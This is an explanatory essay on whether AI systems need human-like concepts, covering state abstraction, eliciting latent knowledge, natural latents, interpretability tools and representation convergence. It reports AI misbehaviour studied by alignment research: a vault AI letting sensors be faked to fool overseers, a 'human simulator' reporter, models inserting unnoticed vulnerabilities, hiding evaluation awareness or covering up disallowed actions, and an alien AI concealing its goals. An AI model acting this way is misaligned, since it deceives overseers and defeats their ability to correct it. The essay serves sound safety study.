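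If ε is zero, the agent loses no reward by grouping states. Li, Walsh and Littman proved this in 2006, in a paper that compared five kinds of grouping. The strictest kind puts two states together only if they bring the same rewards and have the same chance of leading to each group. The loosest puts them together whenever they share a best action. Walsh, Li and Littman summarize that work in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. They report that an agent planning with the loosest kind may not find the best policy, but an agent planning with any of the other four will.

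An agent that takes the best action in every state can't do any better, but grouping states by their best action can prevent it from finding those actions when it plans. Imagine a robot with a pan of cold soup. Once the soup is on the table, the best action is to serve it, whether it is hot or cold, so suppose the robot groups "hot soup on the table" and "cold soup on the table" together. When it plans what to do with the pan, heating the soup and not heating it seem to lead to the same result, so it skips the heating to save time. The robot's ontology can still express the policy "heat the soup, then serve it", but it gives the robot no reason to choose that policy.

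Walsh and colleagues give a similar example from a small grid world with four variables: two for position, a colour and a counter. To preserve the value of every action, an agent has to keep track of the colour and both position variables. To preserve only the best action and its value, it can forget the colour. To preserve only the best action, it needs just one position variable, but planning with that variable alone gives a worse policy.

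Hardly any two real situations are exactly equal in value, so in practice ε has to be larger than zero. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent which plans with such groups will lose at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with an agent that makes every distinction. The proof has three steps. Treating a group as a single state can distort the value of an action by ε, and because the values of later states feed into those of earlier ones, the distortion can grow to ε/(1 − γ). The agent might overrate a bad action by that amount and underrate the best action by the same amount, so one choice can cost it 2ε/(1 − γ). It might make such a choice at every step, which multiplies the loss by another 1/(1 − γ).

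Abel and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the most an agent can earn in total is 1/(1 − γ). Suppose ε is 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.02/0.01 = 2 and the maximum is 10, so the agent is sure to come within 2 points of the best possible result. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.02/0.0001 = 200, which is useless because no agent can lose more than the maximum of 100. In general, the bound is useful only when ε is less than (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. As with the bound in the previous section, a near match in concepts guarantees less when the distant future matters more.

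An AI can preserve every distinction that matters and still act wrongly if it translates our words into those distinctions incorrectly. Suppose an AI's model of the kitchen is accurate to the atom, so it can distinguish everything its owner could care about. If it attaches her word "spoiled" to the wrong arrangements of atoms, it will still throw out the blue cheese, as the original robot did.

It is harder to deny that the AI needs these distinctions. If two situations call for different actions and the AI can't tell them apart, it will sometimes choose wrongly, unless it can ask someone who knows the difference. So under this definition of "sufficiently similar", the claim that a reliable AI needs sufficiently similar concepts looks true, but it is much weaker than it sounded. The AI's ontology could be far finer than ours and divide the world along lines we have never thought of, as long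 as it never lumps together two things that we need to treat differently.

### Who decides which distinctions matter?

The main objection to this criterion is that we can't apply it until we know what people value. Q* is defined by a reward function, and the right reward function for the kitchen robot is the one that reflects its owner's values. Rane and colleagues wanted to align concepts first so that an AI could then learn our values, but under this criterion we would need the values first to say which concepts the AI should have. In practice, Abel and colleagues point out, exact groupings also often require an agent to solve the whole task beforehand, which defeats the purpose of simplifying it.

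One response is to keep more distinctions than any single task requires. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that solves sample tasks and keeps every feature of the world that matters in at least one of them. This requires examples of what people want, but not a complete account of their values. The guarantees hold only if there are many sample tasks, and they warn that the chosen features may not be enough for a rare task. For example, a robot that practised in a thousand ordinary kitchens might never learn to track tyramine.

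Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that human concepts already contain much of the missing information. He regards concepts as tools for obtaining rewards, so a creature tends to group situations together if the same action brings a reward in all of them. His evidence includes a DeepMind program trained to play Atari games, which represented two Space Invaders screens as similar if it predicted similar scores from them, even when they looked different. People also redraw concepts to suit their purposes. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let any landowner block a flight, so the law changed. Sotala guesses that people settled on a new boundary by considering what they already valued, including property and travel.

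If he is right, an AI that learns the concept "spoiled" from people also learns something about what they care about, because people drew the concept's boundary with their health and comfort in mind. Nobody would have to write down their values beforehand. But if concepts depend on the tasks they serve, an AI trained for different tasks should end up with different concepts.

This already happens between people. Traditional Pacific navigators track a voyage by imagining a third island, away from their route, and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge for emergencies, although the navigators sometimes use one that doesn't exist. Sotala himself accepts that rewards don't explain every concept. People also form them out of curiosity, or just by picking up regularities in what they see.

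Another response is to let the people and the AI find out which differences matter as they work. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) imagine someone who asks an AI to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The AI produces bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted less text and bolder shapes. They call this "conceptual misalignment" and divide it into seven parts. Two collaborators may consider different attributes, prefer different values for the same attribute, or disagree about how attributes depend on one another. They may also disagree about what is permissible, what to aim for, what matters most, and what kind of thing they are making.

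Subramonyam and colleagues require only "task-sufficient" alignment, meaning the two sides can differ on any of this as long as the differences don't affect their joint work. A small disagreement about a critical safety requirement can stop two collaborators from proceeding, while much larger differences in background associations may have no effect. They therefore treat the size of a difference and its importance as separate questions, which fits the example of the three robots.

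The collaborators reach this standard through a cycle. Something shows that they may differ, such as the person saying that the poster looks too childish. One of them then tries to diagnose or repair the difference, perhaps by suggesting that they treat the poster as one for a children's museum instead of a birthday invitation. The other accepts, rejects or modifies the suggestion, and they check the result. Neither has to know in advance that the amount of text will matter.

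This is a sensible way to design a poster, since the person can see at once that something is wrong and try again. It would work less well for the chicken, which looks and smells normal, so nobody would notice a problem until someone fell ill. Subramonyam and colleagues support their framework with worked examples, not an experiment, so we don't yet know how often such repairs succeed. Their standard also comes close to the circular definition ruled out in the first section, because differences are "consequential" when they change what the collaborators do. To avoid this, someone has to say which differences would be consequential before seeing how the work turns out.

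### How different are people from one another?

Rane and colleagues suggested that an AI should understand us at least as well as people commonly understand one another. That standard may be lower than it sounds, because people may understand even ordinary words differently. The philosopher Diego Marconi gave "spoon" as an example of a word that all competent speakers understand in much the same way, but *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers can coordinate without agreeing on concepts, questions whether they do.

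To measure how much concepts vary, Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about animals and half about politicians. Each participant had one target and chose which member of each of 36 pairs was more similar to it, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants answered everything twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so the differences between people were not just noise. The researchers then used a statistical model to group people with similar answers, and treated each group as having its own version of the concept.

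The model estimated 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 versions of the concept of each politician, using about 100 people per word. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", gave similar numbers. The researchers conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions in the population. Two random people had about a 14% to 70% chance of sharing a version of an animal concept, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician.

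Participants also overestimated how many others agreed with them. On most questions they guessed that about two-thirds of people would give the same answer, even when almost nobody did. If the same is true outside the laboratory, people often have different concepts without noticing.

Despite this variation, people who disagree about finches can still buy birdseed for each other, so two minds don't need the same pattern of similarities to cooperate. But the study is a poor guide to how much difference we could tolerate in an AI, because the answers had no consequences. Participants didn't have to say which mushrooms are safe to eat or whether a person was in the road. People may disagree much less about poison than about finches, and an AI might differ from us as much overall as we differ from each other, but on concepts where mistakes are more dangerous.

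Readers of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, an essay about whether AI systems will have alien concepts, discussed a similar question. One asked whether two random humans would also be dangerous to each other, since they attach different concepts to phrases like "be helpful". Another answered that human brains all have more or less the same architecture, so only unusual people would differ enough for it to matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that this makes the danger a matter of degree, and asked how much difference is too much and why we should think that AI systems will exceed that amount.

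Nobody in the discussion offered a number, and by the decision-based criterion no single number would be enough, because it matters which concepts differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher whose views the essay is about, expected an AI's concepts to resemble ours most when they help predict the natural world, as the concept of an electron does. He expected less resemblance in concepts about what one can do with things, and the least in concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, such as "easy to understand". If he is right, testing an AI only on concepts like electrons and finches would lead us to overestimate how well it understood a request to be helpful.

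The reader who asked about two random humans also added the condition that the difference in power between them be big enough. Most people can't do much damage with an odd concept before somebody objects. A child who thinks blue cheese is rotten might throw away one wedge, but a food inspector who thought so could have it removed from every shop in the city.

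## Is it enough for an AI to translate into our concepts?

An AI might be able to think entirely in its own concepts and still act correctly, as long as it could reliably map them onto ours when it followed an instruction or answered a question. A doctor does something similar when a patient tells her he has heartburn. She thinks about acid rising from the stomach and may never use the patient's concept in her reasoning, but she can treat him correctly if she knows which conditions people call heartburn.

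Translation is a weaker requirement than similarity. The AI in the previous section that models the kitchen down to the atom can keep that model, but it needs a function that correctly determines from an arrangement of atoms whether food is spoiled, in its owner's sense of the word. Researchers have made more progress on when such a function exists than on how to get an AI to use it.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

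Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how we could get honest answers from an AI whose world model doesn't match ours. Suppose that a person and an AI both watch a video of a garden, and she asks how many trees there are. The AI models the garden as a mass of small moving parts and has no category for trees. Let S be the set of all the ways things could have happened according to her world model, and S′ the set according to the AI's. We would like the AI to work out what happened in its own terms and then apply a mapping c from S′ to S, which groups the small parts into trees. If ω is the video and q is the question, the answer we want is

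Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

where P′(s′ | ω) gives the AI's probabilities for what happened, based on the video. But the AI could also skip c and work out what the person would conclude from the video on her own:

Answer(q, P(s | ω))

The two formulas give the same number of trees unless the video misleads her. If someone has hung a painted backdrop behind the flowerbeds, and only the AI can detect the brushstrokes, the second formula will count the painted trees. Christiano worried that training might favour the second formula because it needs only the two world models, while the first also needs c, which could be very complicated. He wasn't confident, though, that c would be the more complicated thing to learn.

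*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops the problem with a story about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a fake picture, and the predicted video would look perfect. Yet the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

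The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers could train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, perhaps by having a weaker AI run the vault so that any tampering is easy to spot. They would hope that the reporter also answered honestly in cases that people can't check.

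Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The **direct translator** maps the predictor's variables onto ours. For example, the predictor might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and picks the matching value. The **human simulator** uses only the video and the actions, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe.

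| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | Yes |

The training cases are all like the first two rows, so both reporters get a perfect score if every label is correct, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. If people label some cases wrongly, the human simulator will score higher than the honest reporter because it reproduces their mistakes.

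Adding cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on it. A sophisticated enough plan might fool all the cameras, and people would have to keep installing more to protect the diamond from their own AI. Making people better informed also wouldn't get rid of the human simulator, since it would then simulate better-informed people.

This argument shows only that the training could fail. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample. They grant that translating the predictor's understanding directly may be the most natural way to answer questions, in which case ordinary training might find the direct translator anyway. Nobody could tell from the training score whether it had.

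The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they worked, then invited other people to propose solutions, and admitted in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it didn't know how to do direct translation. One strategy in *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so we could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by basing its answers on a hidden fact that nobody cares about, such as the voltage on a wire. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a narrower goal that ARC set itself later, which was to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to. That would be enough to guard a diamond, though not to answer every question we might ask.

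### When does a translation have to exist?

The story of the vault assumes that some mapping from the AI's variables to ours exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions that guarantee this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two things, X₁ and X₂, and agree exactly on how likely every combination of values is, but who may explain what they see with quite different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. Alice wants to know whether her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. If it is, anyone who could read Bob's variable could in principle work out the value of hers. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the direct translator computes this function.

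Both latent variables must satisfy a condition called **mediation**, which means that they explain all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Another condition, **redundancy**, requires that we can work out Λ from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. For example, temperature is a natural latent for two separate chunks of gas in a container that has settled to an even temperature, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of the chunks' molecules. We can get the temperature by measuring either chunk, so redundancy holds. Once we know the temperature, we can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in the other, so mediation holds. Both conditions are very close to true here, but not exactly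 true.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent variable Λ_A is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent variable Λ_B. In the exact case, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent once we know Λ_B. Λ_A is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, so once we know Λ_B, it must be independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so each value of Λ_B allows only one value of Λ_A.

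They also prove that no other kind of latent variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable, because once we know X₁, learning X₂ adds nothing to what we know about it. Alice's variable then has to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so hers has to be a function of X₂ as well. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition. A variable that isn't natural might still happen to translate into Bob's terms, but Alice couldn't count on that without knowing which terms he uses.

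The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine that Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the two batches because the flips are independent once we know it. The median is nearly redundant because both batches almost always have the same one. The theorem therefore implies that the bias nearly determines the median.

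Someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. This is roughly what we should expect, because a thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The median is therefore in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of a half, which happens about 6% of the time if all biases are equally likely. In those cases the uncertainty is close to one bit, so the average is about 0.06. The theorem's bound is the error in mediation, here zero, plus twice the error in redundancy, so someone who knows the bias can have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

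The median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. Even if we know that heads won both times, 900 heads in the first batch makes around 900 likely in the second. The bias comes closer, and Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias of a die as a natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls. But whether the bias qualifies depends on how precisely we state it. We can't determine it to ten decimal places from any batch. If we round it to one decimal place, either batch is usually enough, but the rounded value won't account for all of the dependence between the batches.

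Often there is no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and knowing its value makes X₁ and X₂ independent. For example, a father's height helps to predict his son's. Shared genes and upbringing may explain the connection, but nobody can determine them from either man's height.

The agents also have to agree about the observables. Suppose a microbiologist takes two swabs from the kitchen robot's chicken. Either swab would show whether the chicken is contaminated with salmonella, and the contamination explains why the swabs agree, so it is roughly a natural latent over them. Any AI that predicted both swabs as well as she does, with latent variables that explained why they agree, would have to represent contamination in some form, however alien the rest of its ontology. But the robot predicts nothing about swabs, so the theorem doesn't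 apply to it. The theorem doesn't help with the vault either if the agents agree only about the video. Whether the diamond is there isn't a natural latent over the video, because a good enough fake looks identical.

Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't show how to find the function or how hard it would be to compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. An AI could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still have a reporter that simulates a human. The theorem does count against the strong claim that an AI needs concepts like ours, since Bob's variables can be very different from Alice's and still determine hers. It also gives some theoretical support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, that many minds learn roughly the same concepts because of how the world is structured, though whether they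 do is an empirical question.

### Using a translation without finding it

Lang and Forré (2025) suggest in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that we might benefit from a translation without writing it down. They start from a common training method in which people rate an AI's behaviour and the AI learns to earn high ratings. This goes wrong when people misunderstand what they see. In one early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If we knew what they believed, we could treat their high ratings as approval of grasping the ball rather than of hovering in front of it.

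Suppose that a person cares about a list of features. The strength of feature i in what really happened, ξ, is λᵢ(ξ), and she gives that feature the value Rᵢ. The true value of what happened is then

G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) Rᵢ

She sees only an observation o, such as a video, and believes that feature i is present with strength εᵢ(o). Her rating is therefore

G_O(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ

Nobody has a complete list of anyone's features, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal activity of a capable AI model instead. Let λ̂(ξ) be that activity when the model processes what really happened. A **linear ontology translation** is a linear map Ψ for which Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) in every case, so each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the model's variables. A second set of activity, ε̂(o), represents how things look to her, and the same map must also turn this into her beliefs, so that Ψε̂(o) = ε(o).

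If such a map exists, nobody needs to know what it is. The value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the person's features, and each feature is a weighted sum of the model's variables, so the value is also a weighted sum of the model's variables. An engineer can find weights for which ε̂(o) reproduces the person's ratings, then apply the same weights to λ̂(ξ) to value what really happened. During training, the method uses something like the human simulator to represent what the person believed, and afterwards the engineer replaces it with the model's representation of events.

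The AI also needs the right weights, and many sets of weights may fit the same ratings. Lang and Forré call a model of the person's beliefs **complete** if her ratings leave only one possible value for each outcome. In their example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. As far as she knows, none of the code has a vulnerability, so her ratings fit any value for vulnerabilities, even a positive one. An AI trained with a positive value might learn to insert them.

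The ambiguity disappears if she also rates a fifth piece of code in which she does spot a vulnerability. With invented numbers, suppose she gave the code with the hidden vulnerability a 5 and gives the new code, which seems to her the same in every other way, −15. Spotting a vulnerability must then lower her rating by 20 points, so the code with the hidden vulnerability should also be rated −15. We can correct her rating even if she never finds that vulnerability, provided we know that she missed it.

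In general, a model is complete if we can write the true features of every possible outcome as a weighted sum of the features the person believed she saw in the examples she rated. So she must notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. An owner who had never recognised contaminated food couldn't teach a robot to avoid it through ratings. The AI's variables must meet the same condition when they stand in for the person's features, which may be harder because there are probably many more variables than features.

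Lang and Forré's proof relies on strong assumptions: that people's values add up linearly, that we know their ratings exactly, and that the linear map is exact. The natural latents theorem guarantees only that some function exists, and it might be far from linear. As evidence for a linear map, Lang and Forré point to tools called sparse autoencoders, which use one to turn a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They call constructing ε̂ the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model in the hope that it shares the evaluator's blind spots. But as they acknowledge, a model that plays a role may change only its output, while its internal activity continues to represent what it has detected. They leave experiments to future work.

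### Concepts with no translation

An AI might also have concepts that match nothing in our vocabulary. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI enormous amounts of data, including medical records, weather patterns and traffic. It identifies a crucial factor, which shows up in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a disease we haven't named yet, or it might not fit any category we have, such as disease or violence.

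If so, Cappelen and Dever argue, we can't translate the AI's term, because translating a word means finding one of ours with the same content.

They expect an objection from followers of Quine and of Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's ideas about translation. On Davidson's approach, we interpret a speaker by finding beliefs and desires that would make sense of what he says and does. If we can always do this, we can always translate, and the idea of untranslatable concepts is incoherent.

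Cappelen and Dever reply that the method may fail to produce a translation. We might recognise that an AI is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. This seems right. If the AI's unnamed factor correctly predicts which towns will have more early deaths, we have good evidence that it is tracking something, even if we can't say what. They also reply that the method needs a speaker with beliefs and desires, or at least with knowledge or rational actions, and an AI may have none of these. This second reply seems weaker now than it did when they wrote, when GPT-3 was one of their main examples. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes AI systems that tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. He reports that investigations at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, often depend on what a model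 was "thinking" when it acted.

**Bridging** is one of two alternatives Cappelen and Dever offer when translation fails. It means finding a concept of ours that corresponds to the AI's without having the same content. Our concept might be similar to the AI's or capture part of it, as a description captures part of a painting. Sometimes a systematic mapping is enough. "Ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so no statement has the same content, but anyone who takes it as "I am in pain" will understand most of what matters.

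**Integration** means learning the AI's concept ourselves. Inventing a word, such as "gloobish", for whatever makes the AI's red light flash would tell us nothing new. We would want the word to mean what the AI's own term means. People often borrow meanings from others. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms by deferring to people who can tell them apart. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that we can defer to an AI in the same way, since deferring may involve regarding it as something that knows more than we do.

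They apply this to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. We can't give exactly that law to an AI that has no concept of harm, but we could look for one of its own concepts that is suitably related to harm, such as one whose content depends on how well people's lives are going. The AI would then follow a slightly different law. That would be good enough if the two laws never differed in a case that mattered. The previous section applied the same test to concepts in general.

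Christiano has tentatively argued that concepts we can't understand are less of a problem than they seem, because events we can't understand matter only if they have consequences we can understand. An owner who had never heard of bacteria couldn't grasp what was wrong with the chicken, but she would understand "If you eat this, you'll be ill tomorrow." On this view, an AI has to translate only the results we would care about, not everything it thinks. This is plausible, but it works only if the AI foresees those results and reports them honestly, so it depends on getting a direct translator and not a human simulator.

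### Turning a model's activity into text

Researchers have begun to build translators for real models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a piece of the original model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from that description. Both copies earn a reward when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about what the model was representing.

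This avoids one cause of the problem in the vault, because the reward doesn't depend on what a person believes. But it doesn't directly reward true descriptions either, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code that gave English words different meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still read like plausible interpretations and became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and then confirmed these findings with independent methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

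Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version that more reliably picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It still uses only one linear map per layer, which fits Lang and Forré's hope that linear maps will be enough. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

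None of these tools gives a complete translation of a model's ontology, and research teams now focus less on producing one. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey, writing for the team in December 2026, reports that it now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Part of Anthropic's reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output will miss more of what it is doing. Lindsey reports that turning internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors for deployed models. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line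 of defence.

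## Do AI systems form concepts like ours?

How much an AI has to translate depends on how far its concepts are from ours. John Wentworth, who proved the natural latents theorem with Lorell, thinks that the world favours certain concepts over others. He therefore expects most human concepts to have a faithful and reasonably short translation into the ontology of a powerful AI, which is the most practical form of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky instead expects such an AI to think in concepts alien to ours, at least where it matters. Nobody can yet examine the superhuman systems they disagree about, but researchers have looked for shared concepts in many existing models.

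### What Wentworth and Yudkowsky expect

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that this one disagreement explains most of the difference between his and Yudkowsky's expectations about AI. To show how much depends on it, he describes what would follow if he were wrong.

Suppose people build AI agents far more capable than themselves, whose ontologies can't express human concepts at all. We couldn't give such an agent our values, or even get it to follow instructions reliably, because nothing in its ontology would match what our words mean. It might care about keeping "humans" around, but by its own concept of a human, and it might replace us with something that fitted that concept and used fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside it would find only loose correlations with human concepts. The agent would also realise that its goals would inevitably diverge from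 ours, which would give it a reason to hide its intentions. We could still hope that corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to be corrected by people) is such a natural concept that even an alien mind would have it.

In that world, Wentworth would consider a 99% probability of doom reasonable. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about AI concepts at about 10% to 20%. He also calls the story oversimplified. He thinks a translation would probably exist but be very long, and we would need great precision to get it into the AI. This version is easier to believe, and the natural latents theorem doesn't rule out very long translations.

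Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts are not built from our concepts and called it "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In 2024 he replied to Wentworth with the more graded view described earlier, that an AI's concepts resemble ours most for things like electrons and least for things like "easy to understand". He suggested that an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and the AI has nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. He added that he wouldn't be very surprised if this particular concept did have a counterpart. But he thinks the concepts we most need an AI to share, corrigibility and human values, are among those it is least likely to have, because they depend heavily on a mind's own workings.

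Lucius Bushnaq, a commenter, disagreed about values. Human values depend on what goes on inside people, but so does human behaviour, which an AI that deals with people has to predict. Treating people as agents who pursue goals is an efficient way to do that, so he expects their values to appear in the AI's world model more or less explicitly. Another commenter, xpym, objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they say they value. Bushnaq replied that the AI would need a concept of professed values too, because people use those to understand themselves. He compared this to predicting which mistakes students will make on a maths problem, which is easier if you know the right answer.

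Bushnaq's argument gives good reason to expect an AI to have some concept of human values, but weaker reason to expect that concept to match ours in unfamiliar situations. As xpym pointed out, neither what people say they want nor what they would endorse on reflection forms a coherent system that extends far beyond ordinary life, so there may be no single right answer for the AI to learn.

Yudkowsky suspected that his larger disagreement with Wentworth was over whether present training methods can reliably aim an AI at a chosen goal, even when its ontology contains that goal. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect them to either. So he thinks the rest of the problem would still need to be solved even if he is right about concepts.

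### Do different models converge?

If the world favours certain concepts, systems that learn separately should end up with similar ones, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training goals, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. The training data are like the shadows, and the models are supposedly recovering the world that casts them.

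Their main measure was nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of an item's closest neighbours that two models have in common. They first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models that could solve more of a standard set of visual tasks also had representations more similar to one another. Then they compared vision models, which received pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which received only the captions. The overlap goes up if, for example, the vision model puts a picture of a lighthouse close to one of a harbour and the language model puts the two captions close together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

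The highest overlap in this comparison was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten neighbours. With 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. Part of it probably comes from what captions leave out, because longer and more detailed captions produced a higher overlap.

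"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different AI models might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to be capable of the best solution, if there is one. And neural networks tend to find simple solutions, which rules out many complicated alternatives.

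They also give a mathematical argument, based on how often things occur together. For two observations a and b, their pointwise mutual information is

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability of observing both close together in time. The PMI is positive if a and b appear together more often than by chance, as forks and plates do. Huh and colleagues show that one common type of learner arranges its representations so that the similarity of a and b equals their PMI, apart from a constant. Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share a picture or a sentence. Two pictures then occur together as often as the two matching sentences, so a learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on sentences will arrive at the same similarities.

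In the real world, observations don't match events perfectly. "A full fridge" describes millions of different fridges, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such cases. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but argues that the Platonic interpretation is unmotivated. It points out that the identical PMI values follow from assuming a perfect match between events and observations.

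A study of colour provides some evidence that the idea holds outside the proof. Huh and colleagues calculated how often colours appear together in small photographs and used this to arrange the colours by similarity. This arrangement roughly matched the one that language models learn from text, and both resembled how people perceive colours.

### Which similarities survive correction?

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the apparent convergence comes from spurious correlations, which become easier to find as models grow. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) worked out how much of the convergence does, and identified two ways larger models can look more alike without having more in common.

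Both the width and the depth of models can inflate the scores used to measure their similarity. Width is how many numbers a model uses to represent each item. Some measures take into account the similarities among all the items at once, and when the width is large compared with the number of items, these measures give a positive score even to two sets of random numbers. Depth matters because researchers usually don't know which layers of two models to compare, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each allow 1,600, so chance alone will usually give the deeper pair a higher top score.

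To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures, then repeat the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. They do this many times and find the threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the real score is s and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s is below c. For example, a score of 0.40 looks respectable, but if shuffled captions often reach 0.35, the corrected score is only 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08.

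They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. Before the correction, scores on every measure rose with the language model's ability. The correction reduced the correlation between score and ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment, a popular overall measure. For another overall measure, which rotates and scales one set of representations to fit the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But it stayed at about 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap, the measure Huh and colleagues had mainly used, so their central result still held.

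Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because two models that agreed on all the distances would also agree on the neighbours.

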